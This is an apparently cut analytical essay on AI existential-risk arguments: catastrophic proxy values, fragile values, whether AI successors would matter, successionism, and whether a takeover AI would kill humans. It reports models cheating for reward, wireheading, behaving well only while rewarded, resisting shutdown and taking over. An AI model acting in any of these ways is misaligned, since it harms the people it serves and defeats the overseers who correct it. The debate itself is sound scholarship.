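| Power k | Chance of a crash | Expected value to the AI | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
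| 0 | 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 53% | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.999 | 0.006 |

The AI's results steadily improve by its own standard as the true results get worse. An AI with the correct values would reach an expected true value of about 0.87 at a power of 10. The single error matters so much because it makes the AI rate the worst result as the best.

Larger systems need an even closer match. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. An AI could agree with people about the value of more than 99.9999% of them, all but one, and still prefer the worst. Cross and colleagues prove that if people don't regard any state of the world as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy.

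The result is less severe if people do regard some states as perfect. An AI that gave one of those states the top score might settle there, so a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about all of them as well as about the worst state. This assumes that people give at least three different values to the possible states. If 10 states out of 100 were perfect, the proxy would need at least 11 errors, and this minimum rises with the number of perfect states.

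Cross and colleagues then consider a world that can vary continuously, such as one in which atoms can be anywhere in a box. Developers might require the AI's values to be almost exactly right in all but a tiny fraction of possible states. A catastrophic proxy still exists, however small the fraction and however exact the match. The researchers construct one by starting with the true values, adding a very narrow spike that gives the worst state the highest score, and making some adjustments elsewhere. The spike can be narrow enough for the AI to meet any such requirement.

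Suppose the spike covers a billionth of all possible states. A million tests on random states would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding it, and an AI that examined random states and kept the best one would also have trouble finding it. But if a Boltzmann optimiser valued the spike at 1 and every other state at 0.9, then at a power of about 207 it would be as likely to land in the spike as outside it. Making the spike a thousand times narrower would raise this power only to about 276, whereas an AI searching at random would need to examine about a thousand times as many states. The danger of a rare error therefore depends on how the AI searches as well as on how rare the error is.

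The proof shows that such a proxy exists, but not whether training would produce one. Cross and colleagues stress this limitation. In *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?*, a less formal account of the work, Cross calls the spiked proxy "not particularly natural". The researchers expect that under a strict requirement, the most natural proxies would fit human values well.

Estimating the probability of a catastrophic proxy requires knowing how likely training is to produce each possible value function. One could assume that simpler functions are more likely, but a function's simplicity depends on the computer language used to describe it. In the most general version of this approach, the choice of language can make the estimated probability of catastrophe as high or low as you like. The counting arguments about an AI's goals also failed to establish how likely training is to produce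 each goal.

A stricter requirement, that the AI's value for *every* state be within 0.05 of the true value, would remove the worst cases. The AI might underrate the best state by 0.05 and overrate another by 0.05, so the state it rates highest can be at most 0.1 worse than the true best. The crash at the railway junction could then score no more than 0.05, and the AI would never prefer it to sending both trains straight. Cross doubts that developers could meet this requirement in practice, because one small region they hadn't checked could violate it.

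The same researchers also consider an AI that cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. They imagine a restaurant where an AI buys the ingredients and prepares the meals. It values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals, but better ones please the customers more. If the AI gives too much weight to the number of meals, it may serve as many as it can and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

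An AI like this will end up at a point where it can't increase one good without reducing another. But some of these points may be bad, and for each of them, some set of priorities would lead the AI there. How much people lose depends on the priorities and on what is physically possible. For example, suppose the true value of two goods a and b is 2a + b, but the AI maximises a + 2b. People get 80% of the best possible value if the limit on resources is a² + b² ≤ 1, but only 50% if it is a + b ≤ 1.

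An AI with the wrong priorities therefore wouldn't necessarily leave an empty future, even if it pursued them to the limit. The case for an empty future is stronger when the AI's goal leaves out something essential or gives a very high score to something terrible. Cross and colleagues recommend guarding against such errors by limiting how hard the AI optimises, as quantilizers do.

### Would other people's values be close enough?

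Carlsmith's 2024 essay "An even deeper atheism" points out that if small differences in values are so dangerous, we should worry about each other too. He traces the general argument for fragility to *Goodhart's law*, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The argument is that a powerful optimiser would consider strange options that nobody else would, and the one that best satisfies a slightly wrong goal might be no better for us than a random arrangement of matter, which would be worth almost nothing.

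This argument applies to people as well as machines. People agree about most everyday moral questions, but their principles can lead to very different outcomes when somebody applies them to the whole universe. Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander's comparison with train lines in the San Francisco area. Several lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

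For example, some utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while others care only about reducing suffering. Both would help a person in pain, but with unlimited power, the first group might fill the universe with bliss, and the second might prefer a universe with nobody in it.

Carlsmith also has friends who would accept endless repetition of the best experience, or a life of wonderful experiences inside a machine. These are two of the futures Yudkowsky used to illustrate the loss of all value. If the friends still held these views after careful reflection, by Yudkowsky's standard they would be something like paperclip maximisers. Someone who took the argument to its limit would trust nobody else with the future. They couldn't even trust the person they will be next year, because a book or a love affair might change their values slightly by then.

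Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. One way to avoid it is to suppose that humans would agree if they thought for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. The other way is to deny that small differences in values always lead to a total loss. Carlsmith believes that a great many humans would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If so, an AI whose values were about as close to ours as another person's might do so too.

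That leaves open how close an AI's values would be to ours. Humans have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, so a person who disagrees with us may still be much more like us than an AI is. But anyone who uses fragility as an argument against AI has to say how much difference is too much, and why most humans differ by less than that. Hanson's complaint that the argument would condemn our own descendants is strongest when nobody specifies a limit.

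### Missing most of what was possible

In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that humans could also fail to achieve a near-best future. They ask how much of the future's potential value we would get if humanity survived but nobody made a serious, coordinated effort to reach the best outcome. They define *eutopia* as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best one humanity could realistically achieve.

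They measure value by comparing gambles. Eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a 50% chance of eutopia and a 50% chance of near-term extinction would be better than that future for certain. This standard is demanding, because it means we should risk extinction rather than accept a future with less than half the value of eutopia.

MacAskill and Moorhouse test their view on what they call a common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people live in it at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call this a great success, but it might still have a serious flaw:

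- It might be too small. A whole galaxy of flourishing could be billions of times more valuable than a civilisation that never left the solar system.
- It might treat conscious digital beings as property. Giving them all a vote could also be a mistake on some moral views, because they could soon outnumber humans and take control.
- It might rely on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well.
- It might let whoever reached other star systems first keep them, and so put most of the universe's resources in very few hands.

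History suggests that such errors are common and hard to notice. For thousands of years, most people lived in societies with practices such as slavery and the subjugation of women, which even the victims didn't always see as wrong. Tens of billions of farm animals now live in misery every year, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think this suffering may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing.

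They suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. If there are ten factors and a civilisation achieves 90% of the ideal on each, it gets only about 35% of the possible value:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

A civilisation that scored 100% on nine factors and zero on the tenth would achieve nothing of value. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that losing one component of value could make the whole future worthless, and it doesn't require an AI with alien goals.

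But MacAskill and Moorhouse compare each future with the best one available. By that measure, a happy civilisation of a hundred billion people around one star would look almost worthless if eutopia were a billion times better. They accept that many of the futures that fall short "would be truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Yudkowsky was describing a much worse future, one so dull and pointless that nobody would mourn its loss. An AI with nearly the right values could waste most of what was possible without creating a future like that.

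People might also disagree about which futures are empty. According to *hedonism*, one of the accounts of wellbeing that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss, only conscious experience makes a life go well. A hedonist might see the civilisation without boredom, which repeats one perfect experience across the galaxy, as close to the best possible future. Someone who thinks that a good life also needs knowledge, friendship and real achievement might agree with Yudkowsky that this civilisation had lost almost everything of value.

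## Would an AI successor have values and a life worth something?

A galaxy of paperclip factories would need AIs to run it, and if those AIs enjoyed their lives, the future would contain a great deal of value even though the paperclips had none. The fourth premise therefore also assumes that the successors' lives would be worth almost nothing. Many people who expect AIs to replace us predict the opposite.

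Yudkowsky suggested a simple test in an interview with Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher. He said a good future would contain "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". In 2025 Pressman went through the features an AI would need to pass this test and argued that engineers would have practical reasons to build most of them into any capable AI.

His argument works only if usefulness leads to the valuable features themselves. A useful AI might instead have something that does the same job without the value, as a burglar alarm detects intruders without feeling a householder's fear. Even an AI that began with those features might later replace them with something more efficient.

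### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

To be conscious is to have experiences, such as tasting coffee or feeling cold. Pressman thinks an AI's chances of being conscious depend on how engineers build it. He expects powerful AIs to combine prediction with search, and he assumes nearly everyone agrees that a search program experiences nothing. Any experience in such an AI would therefore be in the neural network that makes the predictions. He thinks an AI is less likely to be conscious the more it relies on search.

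He is fairly sure that language models are aware of themselves in some sense, because they can correctly answer questions about their own earlier intentions. He is much less sure whether they feel anything. He mentions a finding that models say they are conscious when researchers suppress their tendency to lie, and deny it when researchers strengthen that tendency. Companies train models to deny being conscious, so the finding may show that the models represent this denial as false. But models learned from human writing, in which honest speakers are almost always conscious, so they might represent the denial as false whether or not they felt anything.

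Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that consciousness is probably not rare. Many people believe that both humans and octopuses are conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If they are right, evolution produced consciousness at least twice, in very different brains. He adds that most theories of consciousness don't depend on biology. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the mind broadcasts it to many of its specialised parts, and a sophisticated AI could do this too.

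The octopus is some evidence that a conscious brain needn't be laid out like ours. It is weaker evidence that a computer could be conscious, because an octopus, like a human, has living nerve cells and a body that can be hurt. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), Scott Alexander points out that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that current AIs have nothing like them. He says it may be that anything intelligent enough to outcompete us would be conscious, or that only a few of the useful ways to process information involve consciousness.

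Whether thinking well requires consciousness also affects whether a successor could lose it. If it does, an AI that removed its consciousness would become less capable and would have a reason to restore it. If there are other ways to think equally well, an AI that redesigned itself for efficiency could remove its consciousness without changing the results of any of its performance tests. Bostrom's competing software minds lose theirs in a similar way. An AI that valued experience for its own sake would at least have a reason to be careful when redesigning itself.

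### Would there be others to care about?

Pressman gives two reasons to expect many AIs rather than one. Companies plan to run large numbers of them at once, and a single AI spread over several star systems would have to divide. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, so the AI's distant parts couldn't think as one mind.

Alexander says he would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same model already run at once, but he isn't sure that a group of them would be more like a nation than a hive mind. AIs far apart would have to run on separate machines, but they might all have the same character. Copies that kept learning in different places would presumably become different from one another. A maximiser would try to prevent this, though, because a copy that acquired a different goal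 would become a rival.

Caring about others is harder to derive from their usefulness. An AI might regret the destruction of another AI because it had lost a worker, but if the other AI had a backup, the only loss would be the cost of a new machine. Pressman recognizes that human care goes beyond this. People grieve for friends who had been ill for years and could no longer do anything for them. Trying to explain this sadness, he describes wanting to talk to a friend and then remembering that he never will again.

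He hopes that play would lead AIs to something similar. He reasons that if they wanted to have fun, they would want to have it together, and they would have to make sure the other players found the game worth playing. This would involve some equal treatment and concern for others.

But Pressman's own main example of fun is video games. He recommends studying them to learn what humans enjoy for its own sake, because people play them alone for hours with no prospect of money, mates or status. If he is right, a mind can have plenty of fun without company. An AI could also build opponents that were interesting to play against but felt nothing. And while people visit sick friends, an AI that was considerate only to keep its partners playing would have no reason to look after one who could no longer play.

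### Boredom and curiosity

In Yudkowsky's example of a mind without boredom, boredom is something a designer could leave out. Pressman thinks it is more like a safety mechanism that any working AI will need. When a language model repeats a word, it becomes more likely to produce that word again, and it can get stuck. GPT-4o mini's runaway additions in the balancing task may have been a loop like this. Engineers therefore have to build in something that detects repetition and interrupts it. Pressman suggests that human boredom does the same on timescales from seconds to years, and that it may also push us to explore when we have stopped learning.

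This makes it less likely that an AI would lack boredom by accident. But a mechanism for escaping unproductive loops wouldn't stop an AI from repeating productive ones. A welding robot mustn't get stuck halfway through a weld, but its owners are happy for it to repeat the same weld for twenty years. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser could be very good at detecting unproductive loops and still make nothing but paperclips.

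Exploration has a similar limit when its only purpose is to find something better. Suppose that a man cares about the quality of his dinners but not about variety. His usual restaurant scores 8 out of 10. A new one has a 10% chance of scoring 10 and a 90% chance of scoring 5, so his first meal there will score 5.5 on average:

cost of trying it = 8 − 5.5 = 2.5

average gain per later dinner = 10% × (10 − 8) = 0.2

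He should try the new restaurant if he expects to eat out at least 13 more times. But once he has tried every restaurant in town, he should go to the best one every night for the rest of his life. Someone who enjoys variety would sometimes go elsewhere even then.

Pressman is also confident that successors would go on learning, because so many successful designs do. Voyager, an agent that NVIDIA built to play Minecraft, sets itself new tasks as its skills improve. Other systems invent problems for themselves and learn by solving them. Here usefulness does seem to produce real inquiry, at least for a while, since finding out how the world works is much the same activity whatever the reason for it. Alexander agrees that even a paperclip maximiser would study physics. But he doubts it would make music, which seems to be a side effect of how human brains developed, or any art that people make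 mainly to impress each other. A maximiser would also stop doing physics once further discoveries no longer helped it make more paperclips.

### Would it drug itself?

An AI that could reach its own reward signal might set it to the maximum and lose interest in everything else. This is usually called *wireheading*, after experiments in which animals pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Pressman proposes that AIs should learn to dislike wireheading, as they should other kinds of cheating.

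Pressman is hopeful because the problem has come up early, with current models already cheating for reward. An AI that cheats can't complete long projects, because it has to check its own work at each step, and if it fools itself about an early step, the later ones fail. Developers therefore can't sell a reliable general-purpose agent until they have dealt with cheating. He would be much more worried if the problem didn't appear until AIs were superintelligent.

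Commercial pressure would certainly remove AIs that stimulate their own reward signals instead of working, but it is less clear that it would remove the desire to do so. OpenAI's o3 kept its promises when it expected honesty to score well, so a model can behave well for as long as it expects a reward. A successor would have no customers to satisfy, so it might then act on that desire.

A hedonist might approve of a future of wireheading AIs if they were conscious and their reward signal felt wonderful. If the signal was only a number in a computer's memory, that future would be empty, because nobody would be enjoying anything.

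Yudkowsky's list of what makes a future worthwhile also includes free choice. Pressman doesn't consider a sense of free will essential, since physical causes determine our own choices too. He thinks it matters more that the successors don't feel trapped. He is unsure whether they would feel free, partly because companies train today's models not to claim an inner life, which may lead the models to believe they have none.

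### Values that started out as tools

Humans acquired most of these features because they were useful. Play gave young animals practice, friends were allies in a fight, and curiosity led to new sources of food. People now want all three for their own sake. Yudkowsky and Soares's account of sweetness explains how this happens. By the same reasoning, an AI trained for a long time on tasks where exploring and cooperating helped it succeed might come to want both for their own sake.

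Their theory therefore gives some support to Pressman's prediction. They could answer that the urges would probably take forms we wouldn't recognise as good. For example, the AI might enjoy solving trillions of trivial puzzles, which would satisfy curiosity the way sucralose satisfies a taste for sugar. They could also point out that animals evolved urges because they were bad at planning. An AI that already understands the benefits of cooperation may cooperate for that reason and never develop an urge to.

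If a successor did come to value friendship or discovery for its own sake, it would have both a reason to protect that value from change and the means to do so. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly and to build institutions that pursued them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The same methods would preserve a desire to make paperclips equally well, so a lot would depend on what the first successors happened to want. Rivals could still force these successors to give up any values that didn't help them compete.

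### Happy paperclip makers

Barnett thinks AIs' lives could have value even if their goals had none. He asks us to imagine a civilisation of conscious paperclip maximisers who feel satisfied whenever they make another paperclip. He thinks their desire for paperclips is no sillier than a man's longing for an expensive watch. The man and his pleasure in getting the watch matter, even if the watch itself doesn't matter much. So it is a mistake to infer from an AI's arbitrary goals that its civilisation would be worth almost nothing. The inference is even weaker on versions of utilitarianism that count satisfying a preference as good even if whoever has it feels nothing.

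Barnett also questions whether a future under human control would contain more happy beings. Few people want to fill the universe with them. Humans mostly bring other conscious creatures into existence to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. Barnett expects that people who controlled powerful AIs would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families, and that the number of conscious AIs would depend on whether such AIs were the cheapest way to produce what people wanted. The number would also depend on cost if AIs were working for their own ends. He concludes that, for a utilitarian who counts everyone's happiness equally, aligning AI with human preferences might be good, bad or neutral.

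Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued against relying on happiness as a by-product when discussing his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?". Even if an AI's projects happened to involve conscious beings with good lives, he didn't expect those lives to amount to much value, because nobody would be trying to produce them.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose that a paperclip maximiser uses 0.1% of a galaxy's resources to run conscious workers, and that it gets 1% as much happiness from those resources as someone could who was trying. It achieves

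0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

of the happiness that was possible. If humans controlled the galaxy and only 1% of its resources went to people who deliberately created good lives, with full efficiency, the result would be a thousand times better. But a galaxy has around 100 billion stars, and 0.001% of that is still equivalent to a million stars devoted entirely to happiness. So Christiano could be right that almost all the potential value would go to waste, and Barnett could be right that the future wouldn't be empty. Pressman, who also thinks successors could be valuable, warns against being satisfied with a tiny percentage just because the universe is big.

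The workers might also be miserable. Pain evolved because it keeps animals away from harm, and an AI that needed its workers to avoid damage might find pain the most efficient way to do it. An AI that didn't care about suffering would have no reason to look for a kinder method. If the successors were conscious, the future could therefore be worse than one with no conscious beings.

In passages that Hanson quotes from their book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI won't laugh and marvel at the universe once we are gone unless people carefully craft it to be capable of joy, though such an AI is easy to imagine. They compare joy to an imaginary alien custom of keeping a particular prime number of stones in every house. They think few machine minds would happen to feel joy, just as very few species would happen to adopt that custom.

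The comparison holds only if joy matters as little to how a mind works as prime numbers do to building houses. Hanson thinks joy is probably common. Pleasure helps teach animals which actions to repeat, and AIs also need some way to learn this. But neural networks can learn it from a numerical signal, and nobody knows whether that signal comes with a feeling.

### Deserving sympathy and being a good heir

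Christiano asked which AIs would be good successors, which he treated as a separate question from whether AIs can suffer or deserve kindness. An AI could deserve kindness and still be a bad successor. He thought an AI's preferences mattered far more for the long-term future than its experiences, because its preferences would determine what it did with everything else.

Christiano thought many people were too ready to welcome whatever AIs came after us, because they compared AIs to children. In a passage that Barnett quotes, he says it would be just as accurate to compare them to the companies we create. We could imagine "automated PepsiCo" spreading through the universe and maximising something like profit as easily as we could imagine our machine children making strange new art throughout it. Barnett replies that developers train AIs largely on human writing, so even AIs that don't share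 our preferences will probably have absorbed many of our ideas about what is worth having.

Christiano thought some unaligned AIs might make good successors. In his example, which he considered implausible as a plan, we simulate the Earth on a computer and restart the simulation until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. Then we show its members the real world and hand it over to them. They are unaligned in his sense because nobody has designed them to do what we want. But they have evolved in societies as we did, and before the handover we could test whether they were kind, for example by finding out whether they would hand their own world to another civilisation if they were in our position.

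A reader objected that the simulated people would be good successors only because they shared enough of our values, which would make them aligned in the sense that matters. This disagreement is partly about what "aligned" means. Christiano called an AI aligned if it was *trying* to do what its operators wanted, and the simulated people wouldn't be trying to do that. They wouldn't have an arbitrary objective either, since their history would have given them values related to ours. An AI that is unaligned in this sense can therefore be a successor with rich values, so evidence that developers will fail to align AI isn't by itself evidence that the future will be worthless.

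It is hard to say which shared values would be enough. A commenter on *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, a later analysis of Christiano's essay, proposes asking whether an AI takes the interests of all sentient beings into account, but worries that even this standard may be too human-centred. The happy paperclip makers would fail this test, however much they enjoyed their work, because they would turn other sentient beings into paperclips.

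### Our own descendants

If a successor's strangeness makes it worthless, then our distant descendants may be worthless too. Hanson uses this to argue that the reasoning in Yudkowsky and Soares's book proves far too much. He takes all the creatures that selection or training will change and divides them into a small "us" and a much larger "them". By the book's reasoning, they will kill us because we can't predict what they will want and they will be more powerful than us, so we should prevent any such descendants from existing. And if happiness is as rare as the book claims, neither group will have any, so it is hard to see why anyone should care which survives.

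Some people Hanson talked to accepted this summary but said AIs would change much faster. He answered that human culture also changes values quickly, and that he would measure the change by how much the creatures live through rather than by years. By that standard, an AI that thought a thousand times faster than a human would experience a thousand years' worth of events in one year, and we shouldn't be surprised if its values changed as much in that year as ours do in a millennium.

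But the number of years matters to the people who have to respond. One of Hanson's reasons for optimism is that humans may have a long time to observe how AIs behave and reward the behaviour they like. They would have to do this at human speed, so if AIs changed as much in a year as societies do in a thousand, people would have little time to correct them.

Others told Hanson that human desires are less pliable than an AI's. He thought the difference was small, because culture makes people very pliable. He suspected that Yudkowsky and Soares underrate changes in human values because they consider culture less important than DNA. Yet children in every society laugh, play and become attached to the people who look after them, even though societies have disagreed about nearly everything, including whether slavery is wrong. This common nature should keep our descendants recognisable for as long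 as they have brains like ours, but it would give much less assurance about descendants who had redesigned their brains.

Carlsmith examines an earlier version of Hanson's view, in which people who fear AI are "othering" it, treating it as an enemy because it is different. Hanson expected AIs to turn out fairly human, because companies would design them for jobs that humans do now, and he expected laws and social pressure to restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith finds these expectations under-argued. An AI could fit well into the human economy without having human values, and laws might not restrain AIs that held most of the real power.

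Carlsmith takes the other half of Hanson's view, about human descendants, more seriously. Hanson says that human values have changed enormously, more through competition, accident and economic growth than through careful thought. If that continues, people ten generations from now could have values we would find horrifying, even without AI. Carlsmith calls this "important and uncomfortable". He doubts that the change would be quite so extreme, but argues that if our descendants were going to create a world we would consider worthless even after full reflection, anyone who cared about the future would have a reason to try to influence their values. Hanson's comparison would then give us reason to worry about both our descendants and AI, rather than about neither.

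Hanson asks whether we are glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like them. Carlsmith replies that this is a poor test because almost anyone is glad to have the values they have. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad if they understood everything. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps he would agree that it is wrong if we explained why. In that case, preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

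Pressman points out that our society would seem strange and offensive to people from 1500, and he doesn't think successors would be worthless just because they differed from us. By Carlsmith's test, a strange successor would be acceptable if we would approve of it once we understood it. Few people would come to approve of paperclips, however long they thought about them. But the test is hard to apply in advance, and Carlsmith says he is somewhat uncomfortable with anyone trying to control what future people will value.

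### Wanting to be replaced

Someone can predict that AI successors would have valuable lives and still hope that they never replace us, but some people want the replacement to happen. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on how to create a "worthy successor" to humanity, which Faggella organised in New York in September 2025. The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, Faggella told him that most people in the room disagreed.

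Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he thought we should consider letting it do so. Some guests hoped to merge with AI. A researcher from a major AI company said he would accept human extinction, because AIs have learned from human text and so the human spirit would live on in them.

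Vox calls the movement highly influential. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* that few people hold such beliefs, but some of them are in very powerful positions. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, may be one of them. He reportedly argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

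The wish for an AI successor depends on the prediction that its life and values would be worth something. Faggella's argument gives no reason to welcome an AI that isn't conscious, and he doesn't claim that every successor would be worthy. *AI After Us* (Wright and Faggella, 2026) discusses the traits that a worthy one would need and the kinds of succession to avoid. The researcher's argument is weaker, because human text contains cruelty as well as kindness, and training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples of insecure code was enough to make it behave like a villain. People who hope to merge with AI can't assume that they will keep up, either. Alexander points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers alone, but now the human adds nothing.

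Vox's reporter objects that things are valuable only to someone, not from the point of view of the universe, and that humans are valuable to humans. A comment on *Alignment and succession* answers that anyone who says what makes humans valuable has to allow that something else might have more of it. That seems correct, but it shows only that a better successor is possible. Someone could accept this and still favor humanity, just as people who think a parent should save their own child before two strangers can accept that the strangers matter.

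Pressman falls between the two groups. He says it would be an atrocity and a betrayal to replace humanity deliberately, but he would accept some risk of it. He imagines two buttons. The first stands for a 30-year pause in AI development. It carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and leaves the survivors without industry for the rest of human history. The second stands for building AI. It carries a 10% chance that a new species kills everyone and settles the universe, creating 70% as much value as humans would have. If the war would destroy nearly all the future's potential value, the expected losses are

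pause: 15% × 100% = 15%

build: 10% × 30% = 3%

He would press the second button. He adds that he would press the first if the second might produce a paperclip maximiser, which is why he cares so much about what the successor would be like. This change of mind doesn't follow from his numbers. A worthless successor would raise the expected loss from building AI to 10%, which is still less than 15%. To prefer the pause, he would have to think that a paperclip maximiser was worse than nothing, perhaps because it would also destroy any alien civilisations it reached. The example also assumes that building AI would remove the danger of nuclear war. If that danger stayed the same, the second button would carry both risks and be the worse choice however good the successor was.

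Forethought has published a more cautious case for deliberately handing the future over to AIs that reflect on ethics. It argues that if some things are objectively valuable, on most views we should want AIs to pursue them even where they conflict with what we want now. It also argues that if nothing is objectively valuable, reflective AIs will arrive at an improved version of human values. The second claim holds only for AIs that start from human values, since a paperclip maximiser that reflected carefully would arrive at an improved version of its own values. Developers would therefore have to solve much of the alignment problem before such a handover.

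Christiano advised building aligned AI even if we knew how to make an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. People with aligned AI could take their time and still hand over the future later, but they couldn't take it back from a successor that turned out badly. A comment on *The memetics of AI successionism* makes much the same point, that we should leave the choice to future people.

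### Killing people to make room for better ones

Even a successor with everything on Yudkowsky's list would have no right to kill us, because people don't lose their right to life when someone more impressive arrives. Alexander asks us to imagine an alien fleet coming to exterminate humanity and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams, and they are more advanced than we are. He thinks that if we found a way to defeat them, nearly everyone would want to use it, perhaps even Page. This needn't be prejudice against aliens, just as Native Americans weren't being racist when they didn't want English colonists to wipe them out.

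Alexander adds that aliens who wanted to kill us would not be as superior as they thought. An AI that killed billions of people when it could have spared them would have shown how little it cared about anyone unlike itself. But this wouldn't prove that its later civilisation was worthless. Human conquerors have committed massacres, and many of their descendants have lived good lives on the conquered land.

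Barnett agrees that it would be very bad if AI killed everyone, mainly because of the deaths of the people alive at the time. But he doesn't think it would be far worse than ageing, which will kill billions of people over the next several decades if nobody finds a way to stop it. He says that anyone who considers extinction much worse than that values the human species above its individual members. But people can object to extinction for the sake of individuals too. Those who die of old age have usually had most of their lives, and they can leave what they care about to children and friends. An AI that killed everyone at once would cut short the lives of the young and leave nobody to inherit anything.

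## Would the AI kill the humans it replaces?

The fifth premise is that an AI that had taken over the world would kill the people in it rather than leave them alone. Under this premise, the AI already has an alien goal and more power than humanity, so whether it would kill everyone depends on what it would gain or lose by doing so.

*But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) argues that an AI completely indifferent to humans would kill them. Soares thinks it would have several reasons to do so, any one of which would be enough, whereas many people think it would have no reason to go out of its way to harm anyone.

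### Threat, side effect and raw material

People who have just built one superintelligence might build another with a different goal, which could endanger the first even if humans alone might not. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them while they tried to evade the monitoring. The AI would also have the usual instrumental reason to prevent anyone from turning it off.

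The researcher Carl Shulman replied to Soares that several superintelligent guards for every human would not use much energy compared with the human's own body, and that all the guards together would use far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. That seems right for an AI that controls a whole solar system's industry, but an AI that had only just taken over might not have the guards yet.

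People could also die without the AI intending to kill them, much as animals die when humans clear a forest. A story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book ends this way. According to The Spectator, solar cells in the story darken the sky until crops fail, tiny fusion generators copy themselves every hour, and the oceans boil. The equation Freitas used for grey goo can be used to estimate how much industry would make the planet unlivable. Machines that gave off half as much heat as the planet absorbs from the Sun would raise the average temperature from about 15°C to about 46°C, if the Earth's surface kept radiating heat as well as it does now. The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors (a *Dyson sphere*), and the Earth would freeze.

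Finally, the AI might want what living things are made of, since, as Soares points out, plants and animals contain energy. He remembers calculating years ago that burning a square metre of the living world gives about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on it. But Freitas's figures for the mass of living things and the energy in wood imply that the whole biosphere contains only about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a ten-thousandth of a second.

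Soares answers that the AI can use both the Sun and the biosphere, as long as it gets more energy from the biosphere than it spends harvesting it. Extra energy at the start would let it launch its space probes sooner, and because the universe is expanding, probes that leave sooner can reach more galaxies.

### What it would cost to spare us

Some enthusiasts for fast AI development say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them in 2024 by working out how much sunlight the Earth receives. Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc of radius R, and the Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius d is the distance between them:

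share of sunlight = πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The Earth has a radius of about 6,370 km and is about 149.6 million km from the Sun. An AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the Earth would therefore give up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the head of a luxury goods company, had a fortune of about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky says that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would need some reason to want to.

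Keeping people alive without the rest of nature would take even less energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 billion watts, around two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output. Growing their food would take much more.

For an AI that aimed to expand beyond the solar system, losing time would matter more than losing sunlight. It might have to slow its industry to keep the Earth livable, and some distant galaxies would move out of reach during the delay. Christiano, commenting on Soares's essay, guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He estimated that killing humans would gain the AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its eventual resources in total.

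A paperclip maximiser would not give up even a trillionth of its resources to keep humans alive, because its utility function gives no weight to people. The fact that we need so little protects us only if the AI has some reason to keep us alive.

### Would it care even slightly?

Christiano thinks the AI might well have a reason to spare humans. In his comment, he considers it reasonably likely that an AI takeover would kill billions of people, but "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Keeping humans alive would take so few resources that even a tiny preference for doing so would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. We spend far more than that on protecting nature, and would probably spend more on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods we are fairly sure don't exist. An AI's preferences will probably be messy too, and there are many ways it could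 come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it.

Evidence from current models gives Christiano some support. The models that Mazeika and colleagues tested had preferences about human lives, though ugly ones. A commenter on Soares's essay suggests that AIs trained on human culture might also acquire a general respect for the boundaries of other beings. Such an AI might never choose to create humans, but it would try not to violate the boundaries of those already here.

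Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, since it could behave well for many reasons unrelated to kindness.

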